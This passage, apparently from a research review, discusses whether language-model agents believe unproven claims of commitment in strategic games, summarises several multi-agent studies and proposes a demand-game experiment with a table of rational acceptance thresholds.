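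Casey and colleagues then told all the agents that one of them knew which room was deadly, but not which one. The share of honest games in which anyone entered the death room fell from 88 percent to 0.4 percent (1 game in 229). Some of this drop may be due to clearer warnings, because several models began to name the room outright. But the warnings still came without proof, so models can believe an unproven statement when they have independent reason to think that somebody knows the truth. A receiver might similarly be more willing to believe a claim of commitment if it learns that one of the agents it deals with is bound.

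The eight models were Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.6 and GLM-5.2. They are more recent than the models in the other studies, but developers have since released newer ones. The eight differed so much from one another that none of these results reliably predicts how a new model will behave.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies compares a proven claim of commitment with an unproven one. In MixTalk, the claims are about qualities such as a car's condition. Bottazzi and Park compare an assurance with and without proof, but the assurance comes from the model's own instructions. The risk manager follows a fixed rule, and nobody in *Four Bridges* can offer proof.

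Research on promises between models has a similar gap. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* tested four small models (Qwen 2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B, Granite 3.3 8B and Gemma 2 9B) and reports that when they sent one-sentence messages before each round, the share of rounds in which a model switched its move fell from 64 to 19 percent. Average payoffs rose in all four games. The messages affected play although they were not binding, but the experiment did not compare them with binding ones.

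A direct test could use the demand game, with a language model as the receiver and half of all senders committed. Every sender would say that it had bound itself to its demand. The receiver would state the largest demand it would accept before seeing the actual one. A computer would then pick the demand at random, so its size would give no clue about whether the sender was committed. Trials would differ only in the receiver's information about proof. The table shows the correct responses if committed senders always show proof when they have it.

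| What the receiver knows | Probability that the sender is committed | Largest demand worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| The sender shows no proof, and no sender could | 0.50 | 7.50 |
| The sender shows no proof, but half of committed senders could | 0.33 | 6.67 |
| The sender shows no proof, but nine in ten committed senders could | 0.09 | 5.45 |
| The sender shows no proof, but every committed sender could | 0 | 5 |
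| The sender shows proof | 1 | 10 |

A receiver that overlooks missing proof would answer 7.5 in each of the first four rows. One that is suspicious of every unproven claim would give a lower answer, but the same one in all four rows. Only a receiver that draws the skeptical inference would lower its answer as more senders became able to prove their commitments. Asking a receiver for the largest demand it would accept, instead of a yes or no, would also reveal partial skepticism.

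The receiver would need to know from the instructions that committed senders always show any proof they have. Otherwise it could reasonably accept an unproven demand for 7 units, because at a prior of 0.5 there is also an equilibrium in which nobody offers proof. A second version could replace the scripted senders with language models that decide whether to show proof, and a third could let them decide whether to commit at all. These two versions would test which equilibrium the models reach, while the first would test only the receiver's reasoning.

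In a test of how models respond to missing proof, the claim should come from the opponent rather than the receiver's own instructions. Missing proof and failed proof should be separate conditions, since models already respond strongly to failed proof. An unfamiliar setting would also help, because a model may have read about used cars and disclosure in training and could repeat the textbook answer without being able to apply it elsewhere. Researchers would learn more by varying the models and the wording than by running one model on one prompt hundreds of times, which would reveal little about other models.
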